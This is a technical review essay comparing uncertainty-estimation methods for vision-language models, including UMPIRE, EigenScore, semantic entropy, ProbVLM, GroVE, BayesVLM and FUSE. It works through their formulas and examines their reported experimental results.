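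This affects larger samples too. If $k$ answers include only $m$ distinct wordings, at least $k-m$ eigenvalues of $\Phi\Phi^\top$ are zero, and each contributes $\log\epsilon$ to the log-determinant. The spread therefore depends partly on the number of wordings. Chen and colleagues' EigenScore examples show this effect. A sample in which every answer was "electors" scored −2.63, while a sample divided between "substitute" and "a substitute" scored −2.40. Semantic entropy would presumably group "substitute" and "a substitute" together. The difference didn't cause either answer to be flagged, since both scores were far below the threshold of −1.74, but it contradicts the claim in *INSIDE* that embeddings solve the problem of equivalent wordings.

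Even so, sensitivity to the number of wordings may not hurt much in practice. In the semantic entropy experiments, simply counting distinct meanings predicted error fairly well. When Lau and colleagues compared EigenScore with UMPIRE, EigenScore worked better with its constant set to $10^{-8}$ than with the original 0.001.

### What Q measures

The average of $1-p_i$ estimates a quantity called quadratic entropy. An answer $y$ appears in the sample with probability $p(y)$ and then contributes $1-p(y)$, so the expected value is

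$$\sum_y p(y)\,(1-p(y)) = 1 - \sum_y p(y)^2$$

This is the probability that two independently sampled answers have different wordings. If the possible answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, it is 0.58. Unlike ordinary entropy, it doesn't use the logarithms of small probabilities, so rare answers have less influence and a small sample usually gives a steadier estimate.

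The derivation assumes that the answers are sampled from the same distribution used to compute $p_i$. UMPIRE's sampling excludes the least probable tokens, so this assumption holds exactly only if the software also computes $p_i$ after excluding them.

Quadratic entropy ignores meaning, so a high $Q$ may only reflect different wordings of the same answer. In the earlier baseball team example, the model gave two wordings a probability of 0.4 each and a third 0.2. $Q$ would then be about 0.64, although all three wordings name the same team. A low $Q$, however, does rule out serious disagreement in meaning. Lau and colleagues prove that grouping answers by meaning cannot raise quadratic entropy, so if the true value is 0.1, a single meaning must have a probability of at least 0.9.

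$Q$ also cannot distinguish ambiguity from ignorance. Quadratic entropy is 0.66 for both of the hypothetical models given the photograph of 42 and 15.

### The experiments

Lau and colleagues tested UMPIRE on eight sets of questions. For images, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 answered 15,000 questions from VQAv2, 5,000 from OK-VQA, 10,000 from AdVQA, 1,000 from MathVista and 450 from VQA-RAD. Phi-4-multimodal answered questions about recorded speech from SLUE and Spoken SQuAD, and a video version of LLaVA answered questions about short clips from Video-MME. The prompt for these tasks asked for a word or phrase, and each score used 50 sampled answers.

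| Method | AUROC, mean of five image sets | AUROC, Spoken SQuAD | AUROC, Video-MME | Calibration correlation, mean of all eight | ECE, mean of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.677 | 0.766 | 0.694 | 0.736 | 0.095 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.810 | 0.731 | 0.687 | 0.214 |
| EigenScore | 0.792 | 0.807 | 0.800 | 0.789 | 0.232 |
| UMPIRE | 0.804 | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.889 | 0.075 |

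UMPIRE had the highest AUROC on every dataset, but it beat the second-best method by only about one point on images and video and by less on speech. Its gains in calibration correlation and ECE were much larger, although the ECE values depend on min-max scaling, which suits UMPIRE better than the other methods.

UMPIRE's small lead in AUROC was consistent. Lau and colleagues repeated the comparison with three models on VQAv2, OK-VQA and AdVQA, which gave nine pairs of results for each alternative method. A one-sided signed-rank test gave a p-value of 0.00195, or 1 in 512, against each of semantic entropy, EigenScore and length-normalized entropy. With nine pairs, a p-value that low is possible only if UMPIRE had the higher AUROC in all nine. The nine results share datasets, and two of the models belong to the same family, so they are weaker evidence about other models and tasks than nine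 independent tests would be.

Lau and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether the score depends on the image. In one experiment, they kept the sampled answers fixed but recomputed the scores with a noisy image, a black image or no image. UMPIRE's AUROC fell, while EigenScore's hardly changed. The probabilities in $Q$ explain the difference, since an answer that was probable with the original image can be improbable without it.

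In another experiment, the model generated new answers from the degraded images. UMPIRE's average score on VQAv2 rose from 0.886 with normal images to 5.298 with noise and 7.209 with black images. Lau and colleagues report the first increase as 498%, compared with 1.1% for EigenScore, but percentages mean little for scores with an arbitrary zero point. Still, degrading the input makes answers disagree more, so a score based on disagreement already reflects some of the uncertainty that comes from the image. UMPIRE also became less reliable with noise, and its AUROC fell from 0.876 to 0.804.

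### What each term contributes

Lau and colleagues also tested $U$ and $Q$ separately. The table gives averages over all eight datasets.

| Score | AUROC | Calibration correlation | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U$ alone | 0.797 | 0.806 | 0.230 |
| $Q$ alone | 0.813 | 0.844 | 0.071 |
| UMPIRE, $\alpha$ set without labels | 0.812 | 0.904 | 0.062 |
| UMPIRE, $\alpha$ tuned on labels | 0.812 | 0.917 | 0.048 |

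Some of these figures differ from those in the main comparison. For example, UMPIRE's AUROC on SLUE is 0.895 in the main results and 0.822 here, so it is safe to compare figures only within the same table.

Adding the semantic volume $U$ does not improve AUROC on average. $Q$ alone ranks wrong answers above correct ones at least as well as the full score on six of the eight datasets, and it needs no embeddings. UMPIRE is slightly better only on VQA-RAD and Video-MME. Lau and colleagues say the lack of improvement is partly because AUROC depends only on the order of the questions. But adding $U$ can change that order, so the similar results must mean that $U$ and $Q$ mostly rank the questions alike or that the changes help about as often as they hurt.

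The argument for including $U$ therefore depends on calibration, where the results are mixed. Without labels, UMPIRE has a lower ECE than $Q$ on five datasets and a higher ECE on three. On MathVista, the ECE is 0.089 for UMPIRE and 0.029 for $Q$. After Platt scaling, the average ECE over the five image datasets is 0.029 for UMPIRE and 0.038 for $Q$.

A statistical test confirms that $U$ contains some information that $Q$ lacks. When Lau and colleagues added $U$ to a logistic model that predicted correctness from $Q$ alone, the fit improved significantly on all five image datasets. With thousands of questions, however, even a small contribution is statistically significant. The improvement was largest on AdVQA, yet $Q$ and UMPIRE have the same AUROC on that dataset, 0.787.

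Two hand-picked examples show how the terms can compensate for each other. In the first, the model was asked about a "No Littering" sign and wrongly answered "Parking" with high probability, so $Q$ was low. The sampled answers also included "Traffic", "Dump" and "Truck", whose embeddings lie far apart, and the high $U$ indicated the error. In the second, the model wrongly answered "10" to a counting question. The samples included "6", "7" and "8", whose embeddings lie close together because all are numbers, so $U$ was low. But the probability was spread over many numbers, and the high $Q$ indicated the error.

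The "Parking" example also shows how $U$ can be misleading. According to Lau and colleagues, a high $U$ with a low $Q$ indicates one dominant meaning and a few outliers. The same pattern could occur when the dominant answer is correct, and the high $U$ would then be a false alarm.

### The number of samples

A few answers are enough for most of the benefit. On 3,000 VQAv2 questions, UMPIRE's AUROC rose with the number of answers as follows:

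| Answers sampled | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.849 | 0.861 | 0.867 | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.876 |

Going from 5 to 50 answers adds less than one point and takes about eight times as long. Lau and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect stable scores from small samples. They prove that the probability of $V$ deviating from its expected value by more than $\eta$ is at most

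$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2k\eta^2}{L^2}\right), \qquad L = \alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)$$

The bound is correct but very loose. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, $L$ is at least 9.2. For five answers and a deviation of 1, the bound exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out. Even for 50 answers, it is at least about 0.6. The measured AUROCs are much better evidence that small samples work.

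### Long answers and hidden probabilities

The probability of a whole answer shrinks with every token, so for an answer of a thousand tokens it is practically zero, and $Q$ would be close to 1 for every question. For long answers, Lau and colleagues recommend replacing $p_i$ with $p_i^{1/N_i}$, where $N_i$ is the number of tokens. They acknowledge that the result is no longer a quadratic entropy, but it still works to some extent. They tested it on a Qwen3-VL model whose written reasoning averaged 1,740 tokens. UMPIRE's AUROC was 0.745 on MathVista and 0.740 on computer science questions from MMMU, about two points above EigenScore on each.

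Many commercial models provide neither their embeddings nor the probability of every answer. Lau and colleagues therefore passed GPT-4o's sampled answers through LLaVA-1.5 and computed the score from LLaVA's embeddings and probabilities. The score had an AUROC of 0.890 on 3,000 VQAv2 questions.

To see when such a substitute is reliable, they scored LLaVA-1.5's answers with six other models. The AUROC of $U$ stayed between 0.859 and 0.863 for every substitute. The AUROC of $Q$ fell from 0.876 to as low as 0.724, because $Q$ now also measured how much the two models' probabilities differ. With one version of LLaVA-1.6 as the substitute, $U$ alone reached 0.863, compared with 0.840 for the full score. The semantic volume $U$ is therefore more dependable than $Q$ when another model does the scoring, although it hardly improves ranking when a model scores its own answers.

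### Wrong answers that repeat

UMPIRE and semantic entropy target one type of error, which Lau and colleagues call confabulation. A model confabulates when it lacks the relevant knowledge and gives a fluent but arbitrary answer, so its answers tend to change from sample to sample. The term is narrower than "hallucination". OATML, the Oxford research group that developed semantic entropy, notes in its post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that "hallucination" now covers almost every way of being wrong.

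Lau and colleagues explicitly exclude errors that a model repeats, such as those learned from faulty training data, because both $U$ and $Q$ are low for these errors. Sebastian Farquhar, who helped develop semantic entropy, described the same limitation of that method in a University of Oxford announcement (2024). He considers confident, systematic failures the most dangerous kind.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, a wrong answer and a correct one have the same EigenScore, so no threshold can separate them. Asked which team had won the most Stanley Cups, LLaMA answered "the detroit red wings" in every sample, but the correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens. The EigenScore was −2.63, the same as for another question that LLaMA answered correctly with "electors" in every sample.

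Chen and colleagues associate extreme values inside the model with repeated wrong answers. They tried to reduce such unanimity by limiting those values, which raised EigenScore's AUROC by only 0.6 to 1.2 points in four tests.

Although UMPIRE isn't meant to detect repeated errors, its evaluation counts every wrong answer. The published results do not show how many of the errors it missed were repeated answers and how many were answers that varied too little to be detected.

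## Measuring ambiguity in the image and question with probabilistic embeddings

UMPIRE needs several sampled answers to produce a score. A measure of ambiguity could in principle work before the model answers, using only the embeddings of the image and text. This requires add-ons that turn each embedding into a probability distribution.

### Why a single vector is not enough

Suppose embeddings lie on a circle, and photographs of three different dogs lie at −40°, 0° and 40°. The caption "a dog" fits all three, so CLIP's training would pull its embedding toward all of them and leave it near 0°. The caption "a dachshund asleep on a green sofa" fits only the middle photograph, so its embedding would also end up near 0°. The two captions then have nearly the same embedding, although "a dog" is much vaguer. Vector length can't record the difference either, because cosine similarity ignores it.

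Images have the same problem. A photograph of a busy street fits captions about the traffic, the shops or the weather, but it also gets only one vector.

### ProbVLM

Upadhyay, Karthik and colleagues (2023), in *ProbVLM*, leave the encoder unchanged and train two small networks, one for image embeddings and one for text embeddings. In each dimension, the network takes the original value $z$ and predicts a center $\hat{z}$, a scale $\alpha$ and a shape $\beta$. A shape of 2 gives the usual bell curve, and smaller values give heavier tails. Training minimizes

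$$\left(\frac{|\hat{z}-t|}{\alpha}\right)^{\beta} - \log\frac{\beta}{\alpha} + \log\Gamma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $t$ is a target. One part of the loss uses the original embedding as the target, which keeps the center close to it. Another part uses the embedding of the matching image or caption, so the distribution has to be wide enough to cover the input's partners.

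With the center fixed and $\beta = 1$, the best scale $\alpha$ is the average distance to the targets. If we count only the partners in the circle example, this average would be about 27° for "a dog" and 0° for the dachshund caption, so $\alpha$ is a sensible measure of how widely the matching images vary.

However, the network receives only the embedding. If two captions had identical embeddings, as in the example, ProbVLM would give both the same width. The method depends on real embeddings having hundreds of dimensions, so that vague and precise captions can have different embeddings.

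Upadhyay and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty separately. They run the network $M$ times with dropout and measure how much the predicted center moves:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{\alpha^2\,\Gamma(3/\beta)}{\Gamma(1/\beta)}}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\Big(\hat{z}_m - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}\hat{z}_j\Big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

This is the same division that Kendall and Gal used for depth prediction.

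### Gaussian processes

In *Probabilistic Embeddings for Frozen Vision-Language Models*, Venkataramanan, Bodesheim and Denzler (2025) object that neural networks tend to be badly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs or after training on few examples, so their method, GroVE, uses Gaussian processes instead.

A Gaussian process estimates an unknown function from examples and gives both a value and a variance at every point. It assumes that nearby inputs have similar outputs. A kernel sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance, and GroVE uses

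$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is a length scale. Take a function of one variable with $\ell = 1$, and suppose its exact values are known at $x=0$ and $x=1$. Before any observations, the variance is 1 everywhere. Afterward it is:

| $x$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The variance is close to zero between the two observations and returns to 1 far away from them. It depends only on where the observations are, so observing the values 5 and 5 gives the same variances as observing 5 and −5.

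### How GroVE works

1. A frozen encoder, CLIP or a similar model called BLIP, turns each training image and its caption into two embeddings. CLIP's have 512 dimensions.
2. GroVE assigns each image-caption pair one latent point, a short vector that both share. It has five coordinates for general photographs and ten for datasets of birds and flowers. Training adjusts the positions of these points.
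3. Two Gaussian processes map the latent point back to the embeddings, one to the image embedding and one to the text embedding. Because the inputs to these processes are themselves learned, the model is a Gaussian process latent variable model.
4. An exact Gaussian process relates every training example to every other, at a cost that grows with $N^3$ for $N$ examples. GroVE summarizes the examples with $M = 250$ inducing points, which reduces the cost to the order of $NM^2$. For the 113,287 training images of COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, that is a saving of about 200,000 times.
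5. Training minimizes $\lambda_1 L_{\text{emb}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{KL}}$, with $\lambda_1 = 0.01$ and $\lambda_2 = 400$. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction of the embeddings. The second is an alignment term, which penalizes differences between the distributions predicted for an image and for its caption.
6. A new image or caption has no latent point yet. GroVE starts from a random point and moves it until the matching process reproduces the new embedding well. It then computes the variance at that point and averages it over all dimensions.

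In one dimension, the standard formula for the variance at a latent point $x$ is

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - A K A^\top + A S A^\top, \qquad A = k(x,V)\,K^{-1}$$

Here $V$ is the set of inducing points, $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between them, and $S$ describes the remaining uncertainty about the function's values there. Far from all inducing points, $A$ is close to zero, so the variance is close to $k(x,x) = 1$. At an inducing point, the first two terms cancel, leaving only the part from $S$. Venkataramanan and colleagues print the last two terms with their signs reversed, presumably by mistake, since that would make the variance largest near the inducing points.

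GroVE is slow because it searches for the latent point. In one experiment, it took 392 milliseconds per example, compared with 33 for ProbVLM and 30 for CLIP alone.

### Checking the variance against retrieval errors

Venkataramanan and colleagues tested the variance mainly on retrieval, where the system has to find the test-set caption that matches an image, or the image that matches a caption. They used two datasets of general photographs, COCO and Flickr30k, as well as CUB (200 bird species) and Oxford Flowers (102 flower categories). Recall@1 is the share of queries for which the system's first choice is correct.

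They sorted the queries into levels by uncertainty and computed Recall@1 for each level. $S$ is the rank correlation between level and Recall@1, which is −1 if recall falls at every step. $R^2$ measures how closely the fall fits a straight line. The table gives the product $-S \cdot R^2$ for CLIP, where 1 is ideal. For the fixed embeddings, the uncertainty is the cosine distance between image and text.

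| Dataset | Image to text: fixed | ProbVLM | GroVE | Text to image: fixed | ProbVLM | GroVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| COCO | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.46 | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Flowers | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

GroVE beat ProbVLM in all eight comparisons here and in all eight with BLIP. It also beat plain cosine distance in every comparison on birds and flowers, but lost to it in three of the eight on general photographs. The largest loss was in finding COCO images with BLIP, where GroVE scored 0.22 and cosine distance scored 0.80.

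GroVE also did better than ProbVLM with very little training data. Trained on three images from each of 150 bird species, it scored 0.35 for image-to-text retrieval and 0.31 for text-to-image, while ProbVLM's scores were negative. However, replacing GroVE's kernel with a Matérn kernel, another standard choice, reduced its image-to-text score on COCO from 0.79 to 0.27 or 0.52, depending on the smoothness setting.

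The measure is coarse. The rank correlations for fixed embeddings are all multiples of 0.1, which suggests that there were only five levels. The product also does not depend on how far recall falls. A score would get a perfect 1 if recall dropped in equal steps from 52% to 50%, even though it would be almost useless for finding errors.

Some of the competing methods may also have been weak. For three older ones (PFE, PCME and PCME++), the search over learning rates selected the smallest value available, $10^{-8}$. Weights barely change at that rate, so these networks may have stayed close to their random initial state. ProbVLM used a rate 10,000 times higher, so this concern does not apply to it.

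GroVE also changes the retrieval results, which is a more serious problem for predicting a VLM's errors. It ranks candidates by the distance between its own distributions, and on COCO this lowers Recall@1 from 0.715 to 0.512 for image-to-text retrieval and from 0.515 to 0.288 for text-to-image. GroVE therefore partly causes the errors that its variance predicts. A model such as LLaVA would still use the original encoder's features, and the retrieval results don't show how well the variance predicts errors made with those features.

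The same work includes one test on question answering, with BLIP on VQAv2. GroVE had an ECE of 0.24, compared with 0.56 for fixed embeddings and 0.69 for ProbVLM, at a similar accuracy of about 77%. That looks like a large improvement, but a constant confidence of 1 would have had an ECE of about 0.225 at GroVE's accuracy. The conversion from uncertainty to confidence is partly to blame. It computes

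$$\mathrm{conf}(a) = 1 - \mathrm{softmax}(u(a))$$

over the candidate answers, where $u(a)$ is the uncertainty of answer $a$. Ten equally uncertain candidates would each get a confidence of 0.9, even if only one of them could be correct. Venkataramanan and colleagues report accuracy and ECE for this task but no AUROC, so the test doesn't show whether the variance ranks wrong answers above correct ones.

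### What GroVE's variance measures

Venkataramanan and colleagues interpret the variance as ambiguity. They argue that an ambiguous input is compatible with many latent points, and that uncertainty about the latent point carries over into the predicted embedding. The first claim is plausible, since "a dog" could belong to many image-caption pairs, each with its own latent point.

But the variance formula takes a single latent point and has no term for how many other points would have fitted the input. Adding such a term would not be enough, because GroVE computes a caption's variance with the text process. All the latent points that fit the caption "a dog" reproduce roughly the same text embedding, so the text process's predictions would vary little among them. The image process's predictions would vary much more, since those points correspond to different photographs.

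The formula depends on distance from the inducing points, which lie where the training data are. This distance measures unfamiliarity, which researchers usually count as epistemic uncertainty. The variance could even rank a vague input as less ambiguous than a precise one. A vague caption such as "a man standing outside" resembles many captions in COCO, so its latent point should lie near the inducing points and have low variance. A precise description of a rare orchid would probably lie far from them and have high variance.

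Ambiguity may still affect the variance through the alignment term. For two bell curves with equal variance $s$ and centers a distance $\Delta$ apart, the penalty is $\Delta^2/(2s)$. When the centers for an image and its caption are hard to bring together, training can reduce the penalty by widening both curves. It is unknown how much of the final variance comes from this effect.

### BayesVLM

*Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (Baumann, Li and colleagues, 2024) also attaches distributions to CLIP's embeddings, but to measure uncertainty about the model's weights. Its method, BayesVLM, trains no new network. CLIP's image encoder ends in a matrix $P$ that converts a feature vector $\varphi$ into the embedding $P\varphi$, and the text encoder ends in a similar matrix. BayesVLM treats the entries of these two matrices as uncertain and all earlier weights as fixed.

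It estimates the uncertainty with a Laplace approximation, which uses the curvature of the training loss around the trained weights. If a small change in a weight raises the loss sharply, the training data determine that weight closely. If the loss barely changes, other values would have served almost as well. Baumann and colleagues measured the curvature on 327,680 image-text pairs. The resulting covariance of an image embedding is

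$$\left(\varphi^\top \tilde{A}^{-1} \varphi\right)\tilde{B}^{-1}$$

The matrices $\tilde{A}$ and $\tilde{B}$ are the same for every image, so only the number in brackets varies. $\tilde{A}$ records how often features point in each direction in the training data. If $\tilde{A}$ is diagonal with values 100 and 1, a feature vector of length 1 gives 0.01 in the common direction and 1 in the rare direction, so the variance is a hundred times as large in the rare direction. The calculation does not use the number of captions that would fit the image.

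For classification, BayesVLM computes the mean $m$ and variance $v$ of the cosine similarity between the image and the description of each class. With CLIP's scaling constant $t$, the class probabilities are

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{t\,m}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}t^2 v}}\right)$$

A larger variance shrinks the scores and so makes the probabilities less extreme.

Baumann and colleagues tested this on seven image classification datasets without training on any of them. The average ECE was 0.062 for a small CLIP model, 0.038 after temperature scaling (which divides all scores by one fitted constant) and 0.023 for BayesVLM. Accuracy hardly changed on most of the datasets, and the extra calculation added less than 5% to the running time.

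BayesVLM's advantage was smaller with other encoders. With a larger CLIP model, it had the lowest ECE on four of the seven datasets. With SigLIP, a similar encoder from Google whose training data are not public, BayesVLM had the lowest ECE on two and did worse than the unmodified model on four.

One robustness check also conflicts with the main results. A setting called the pseudo-data count compensates for measuring the curvature on only a sample of the training data. Baumann and colleagues say they used a value of 4 and report an ECE of 0.019 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Yet their sensitivity test gives 0.043 for a value of 3 and 0.048 for a value of 5, both worse than the 0.031 of temperature scaling. Unless calibration improves abruptly at 4, the two experiments must differ in some other way.

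### One observation, two interpretations

Damaging the inputs generally increased the variance in both GroVE and BayesVLM. For GroVE, Venkataramanan and colleagues masked increasingly large parts of images and captions, and the variance rose steadily with three CLIP encoders. For BayesVLM, Baumann and colleagues covered parts of an image with grey squares and replaced letters of its description with "x". In the example they show, the variance of the cosine similarity generally rose. Venkataramanan and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign of ambiguity, while Baumann and colleagues interpret it as model uncertainty under distribution shift, where inputs differ from the training data.

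Masking can't settle which interpretation is right, because it makes the input more ambiguous by removing information and also makes the image unlike those in the training data. A better test would separate these two effects, for example by comparing vague captions in everyday wording with precise captions about rare subjects.

Active learning gives some indirect evidence that GroVE's variance contains a good deal of epistemic uncertainty, at least for images unlike its training data. In active learning, the system selects the examples that people should label next. Labels help most where the model lacks knowledge, and they help little when an example is inherently ambiguous. Venkataramanan and colleagues trained GroVE on COCO and used its variance to select bird images, 500 at a time, for further training of CLIP. This improved retrieval more than random selection or the other methods did.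 BayesVLM, which is designed to estimate epistemic uncertainty, also did better than random selection in a similar experiment.

Kendall and Gal's test would be more direct. It checks whether the variance shrinks as training data are added. Venkataramanan and colleagues trained GroVE on different fractions of COCO, but they reported only how well the variance tracked retrieval errors.

If the variance reflects both ambiguity and unfamiliarity, that is not necessarily a problem for predicting errors, because both can lead to wrong answers. It matters more when a method combines the variance with answer disagreement, as FUSE does by turning the variance into a prior. An unfamiliar image may raise both the variance and the disagreement, and the combined score would then count the same uncertainty twice.

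### From captions to questions

Even a perfect measure of how many captions fit an image would not measure how ambiguous a question about it is. The busy street fits many captions, but "What color is the bus?" has one answer if there is one bus. Conversely, the photograph of a 42 and a 15 is clear, and so is the question about "the number", but together they are ambiguous. ProbVLM and GroVE compute separate variances for the image and the text, so neither variance can reflect ambiguity that arises only from combining the two.

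Questions also differ from the captions these add-ons are trained on. GroVE's results on new datasets suggest this could be a problem, particularly for text. After training on COCO, its score for image-to-text retrieval was 0.69 on flowers and 0.41 on birds. For text-to-image retrieval, where the query is a caption, the scores were 0.09 and 0.04, so the variance barely predicted which queries would fail.

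## How FUSE combines the two signals

FUSE describes each question by one hidden number, $u$, which should be larger when the model is more uncertain. It first estimates $u$ from the image and the question. It then samples answers and uses the spread of their embeddings to correct the estimate. In Bayesian terms, the first estimate is the prior, the spread is the evidence, and the corrected estimate is the posterior.

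### The prior

Zhang and Carlone take the prior from Gaussian processes like GroVE's, training them for the CLIP image encoder in LLaVA-1.5 and for CLIP's matching text encoder. They train on a combination of COCO, Flickr30k and VQAv2, so the texts presumably include questions as well as captions, which should reduce the mismatch between the two. But LLaVA-1.5 doesn't use CLIP's text encoder to answer, so the text half of the prior describes an embedding that doesn't affect the answer.

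For each question, the processes supply one covariance matrix for the image embedding, $\Sigma_I$, and one for the text embedding, $\Sigma_T$. Both embeddings have $D = 768$ dimensions. FUSE reduces the two matrices to a single number:

$$s = \frac{1}{2D}\Big[\log\det\Sigma_I + \log\det\Sigma_T\Big]$$

$s$ is the average log variance over all 1,536 directions. If the variance is 0.04 in every direction for the image and 0.01 for the question, $s$ is −3.9. It is also −3.9 if both variances are 0.02. A vague image with a precise question can therefore have the same $s$ as an image and question that are both moderately vague.

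FUSE then gives $u$ a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_0^2$ and a mean that depends on $s$:

$$m_0 = \alpha_0 + \beta_0 s$$

With $\alpha_0 = 0.8$ and $\beta_0 = 0.1$, for example, an $s$ of −4 gives a prior mean of 0.4. The variance $\sigma_0^2$ describes how far the true $u$ tends to lie from this estimate. Zhang and Carlone chose the straight line as a simple first-order approximation. They also treat the formula for $s$ as a design choice, requiring only that it measure how dispersed the embeddings are.

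### The evidence

FUSE next samples $n$ answers and takes the last-layer embedding of each answer's final token, a vector $r_i$ of $d$ numbers. It treats these vectors as independent draws from a normal distribution:

$$r_i \mid u \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; e^{u}\,\Sigma_r)$$

The matrix $\Sigma_r$ is the same for all questions and describes the directions in which answers vary. The factor $e^u$ scales this matrix, so raising $u$ by 0.69 doubles every variance.

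Zhang and Carlone chose this statistical model because it gives exact formulas and makes the spread of the answers grow with uncertainty. They defend using a single bell curve by arguing that LLaVA is trained to give one standard answer to each input, so several separate groups of answers would be unusual. Their own examples fit this argument poorly. The vision-language model answered "Man", "Vandal", "Germs", "Someone" and "Dog" when asked who leaves a toilet in the pictured state.

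To simplify the calculation, they estimate $\Sigma_r$ from the answers to many questions and use it to whiten the embeddings. Whitening is a linear transformation that, if the model holds, leaves all coordinates independent and with equal variance. With the whitened embeddings as the rows of a matrix $R$, the evidence is

$$V = \log\det(RR^\top)$$

This is UMPIRE's semantic volume without the constant $\epsilon$ and without the division by twice the number of answers.

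The key step is to show that $V$ rises in a straight line with $u$. Under the model, $R = e^{u/2}\,\Omega$, where every entry of $\Omega$ is an independent standard normal number. $RR^\top$ is therefore $e^u$ times $\Omega\Omega^\top$. Multiplying an $n \times n$ matrix by $e^u$ multiplies its determinant by $e^{nu}$, which gives

$$V = n\,u + \log\det(\Omega\Omega^\top)$$

The last term is random but doesn't depend on $u$. We can find its distribution by building the box spanned by the rows of $\Omega$ one edge at a time. The squared length of the first edge is a sum of $d$ squared standard normal numbers, so it has a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. Adding the second edge multiplies the squared volume by the squared distance from the end of that edge to the line through the first. Only the $d-1$ directions perpendicular to the line contribute to this distance, so its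 square has $d-1$ degrees of freedom. Each later edge has one fewer, which leaves $d+1-n$ for the last.

The log-determinant is therefore a sum of $n$ independent log chi-squared variables, a result that *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix* (2013) also states. Adding up their means and variances, for which *On the Statistical Complexity of Sample Amplification* (2022) gives the same formulas as FUSE, yields

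$$a = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\psi\!\left(\tfrac{d+1-j}{2}\right) + \log 2\right], \qquad \tau^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\psi_1\!\left(\tfrac{d+1-j}{2}\right)$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, and $\psi_1$ is the derivative of $\psi$. With $k$ degrees of freedom and $k$ large, each mean is close to $\log k$ and each variance is close to $2/k$. FUSE treats the sum as normal, so that

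$$V \mid u \sim \mathcal{N}(a + n\,u,\; \tau^2)$$

Zhang and Carlone justify the normal shape with a central limit theorem, letting $d$ grow while $n$ stays fixed. That theorem applies only when the number of terms grows, but the number of terms here is $n$. Their conclusion still holds because the logarithm of a single chi-squared variable approaches a normal distribution as its degrees of freedom increase.

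The slope $n$ is the number of answers, although the FUSE paper describes it as the dimension of the embeddings and writes it as $d$ in part of a later proof. A $d \times d$ version of the determinant would be zero, since 50 vectors can't span thousands of dimensions.

### The posterior

Solving the evidence equation for $u$ gives an estimate based on the answers alone:

$$\hat{u} = \frac{V - a}{n}, \qquad \text{with variance } \frac{\tau^2}{n^2}$$

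Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the evidence. When both are normal, the result is normal too, and its mean is an average of the two estimates weighted by their precisions (one divided by the variance):

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{post}}^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + \frac{n^2}{\tau^2}, \qquad m_{\text{post}} = \kappa\, m_0 + (1-\kappa)\,\hat{u}$$

The weight of the prior, $\kappa = \sigma_{\text{post}}^2/\sigma_0^2$, is its share of the total precision.

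Suppose the input suggests a value of 0.4 with variance 0.04, and the answers suggest 0.8 with variance 0.01. The precisions are 25 and 100. The posterior variance is 1/125 = 0.008, and the posterior mean is

$$\frac{25 \times 0.4 + 100 \times 0.8}{125} = 0.72$$

The answers count four times as much as the input because their variance is a quarter of the input's. With the same variances, the formula would also help with the photograph that is too blurred to show any sport but that the model always labels "tennis". If the blur raised the prior to 0.8 and the agreement among the answers gave 0.2, the posterior mean would be 0.32, higher than the value from the answers alone.

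A weighted average treats ambiguity and disagreement as two measurements of the same quantity, so when the answers disagree about a clear picture, the picture's clarity lowers the score, here from 0.8 to 0.72. Kendall and Gal add the two kinds of uncertainty, so a clear picture never reduces their total. The variance decomposition that Zhang and Carlone use to motivate FUSE is also a sum. Averaging is reasonable if the disagreement is a noisy measurement that the input can help correct. It is harder to defend if the model lacks a fact, such as an aircraft's date, because a sharp photograph doesn't supply it.

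### The final score

FUSE's score adds a multiple of the posterior standard deviation to the posterior mean:

$$u^\star = m_{\text{post}} + z\,\sigma_{\text{post}}$$

In the toy case with $z = 1$, this is 0.72 + 0.09 = 0.81. The score is a cautious upper estimate, so if two questions have the same mean, the one with the less certain estimate gets the higher score.

However, the posterior variance is the same for every question, because it depends on $\sigma_0^2$, which is fixed after calibration, and on $n$ and $d$, which don't change between questions. The added term is therefore a constant, so it can't change how the questions rank, and min-max scaling would remove it. Zhang and Carlone choose $z$ by trying a range of values and keeping the one with the best AUROC on held-out questions, but under their formulas every value gives the same AUROC.

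The step-by-step algorithm also differs from this definition. It adds $z\,\sigma_{\text{post}}^2$ to the mean and, for new questions, compares the mean alone with the threshold. In the toy case, a threshold of 0.75 would make FUSE abstain under the definition (0.81) and answer under the algorithm (0.72). The difference matters little in practice because the real standard deviation is far smaller than in the toy case.

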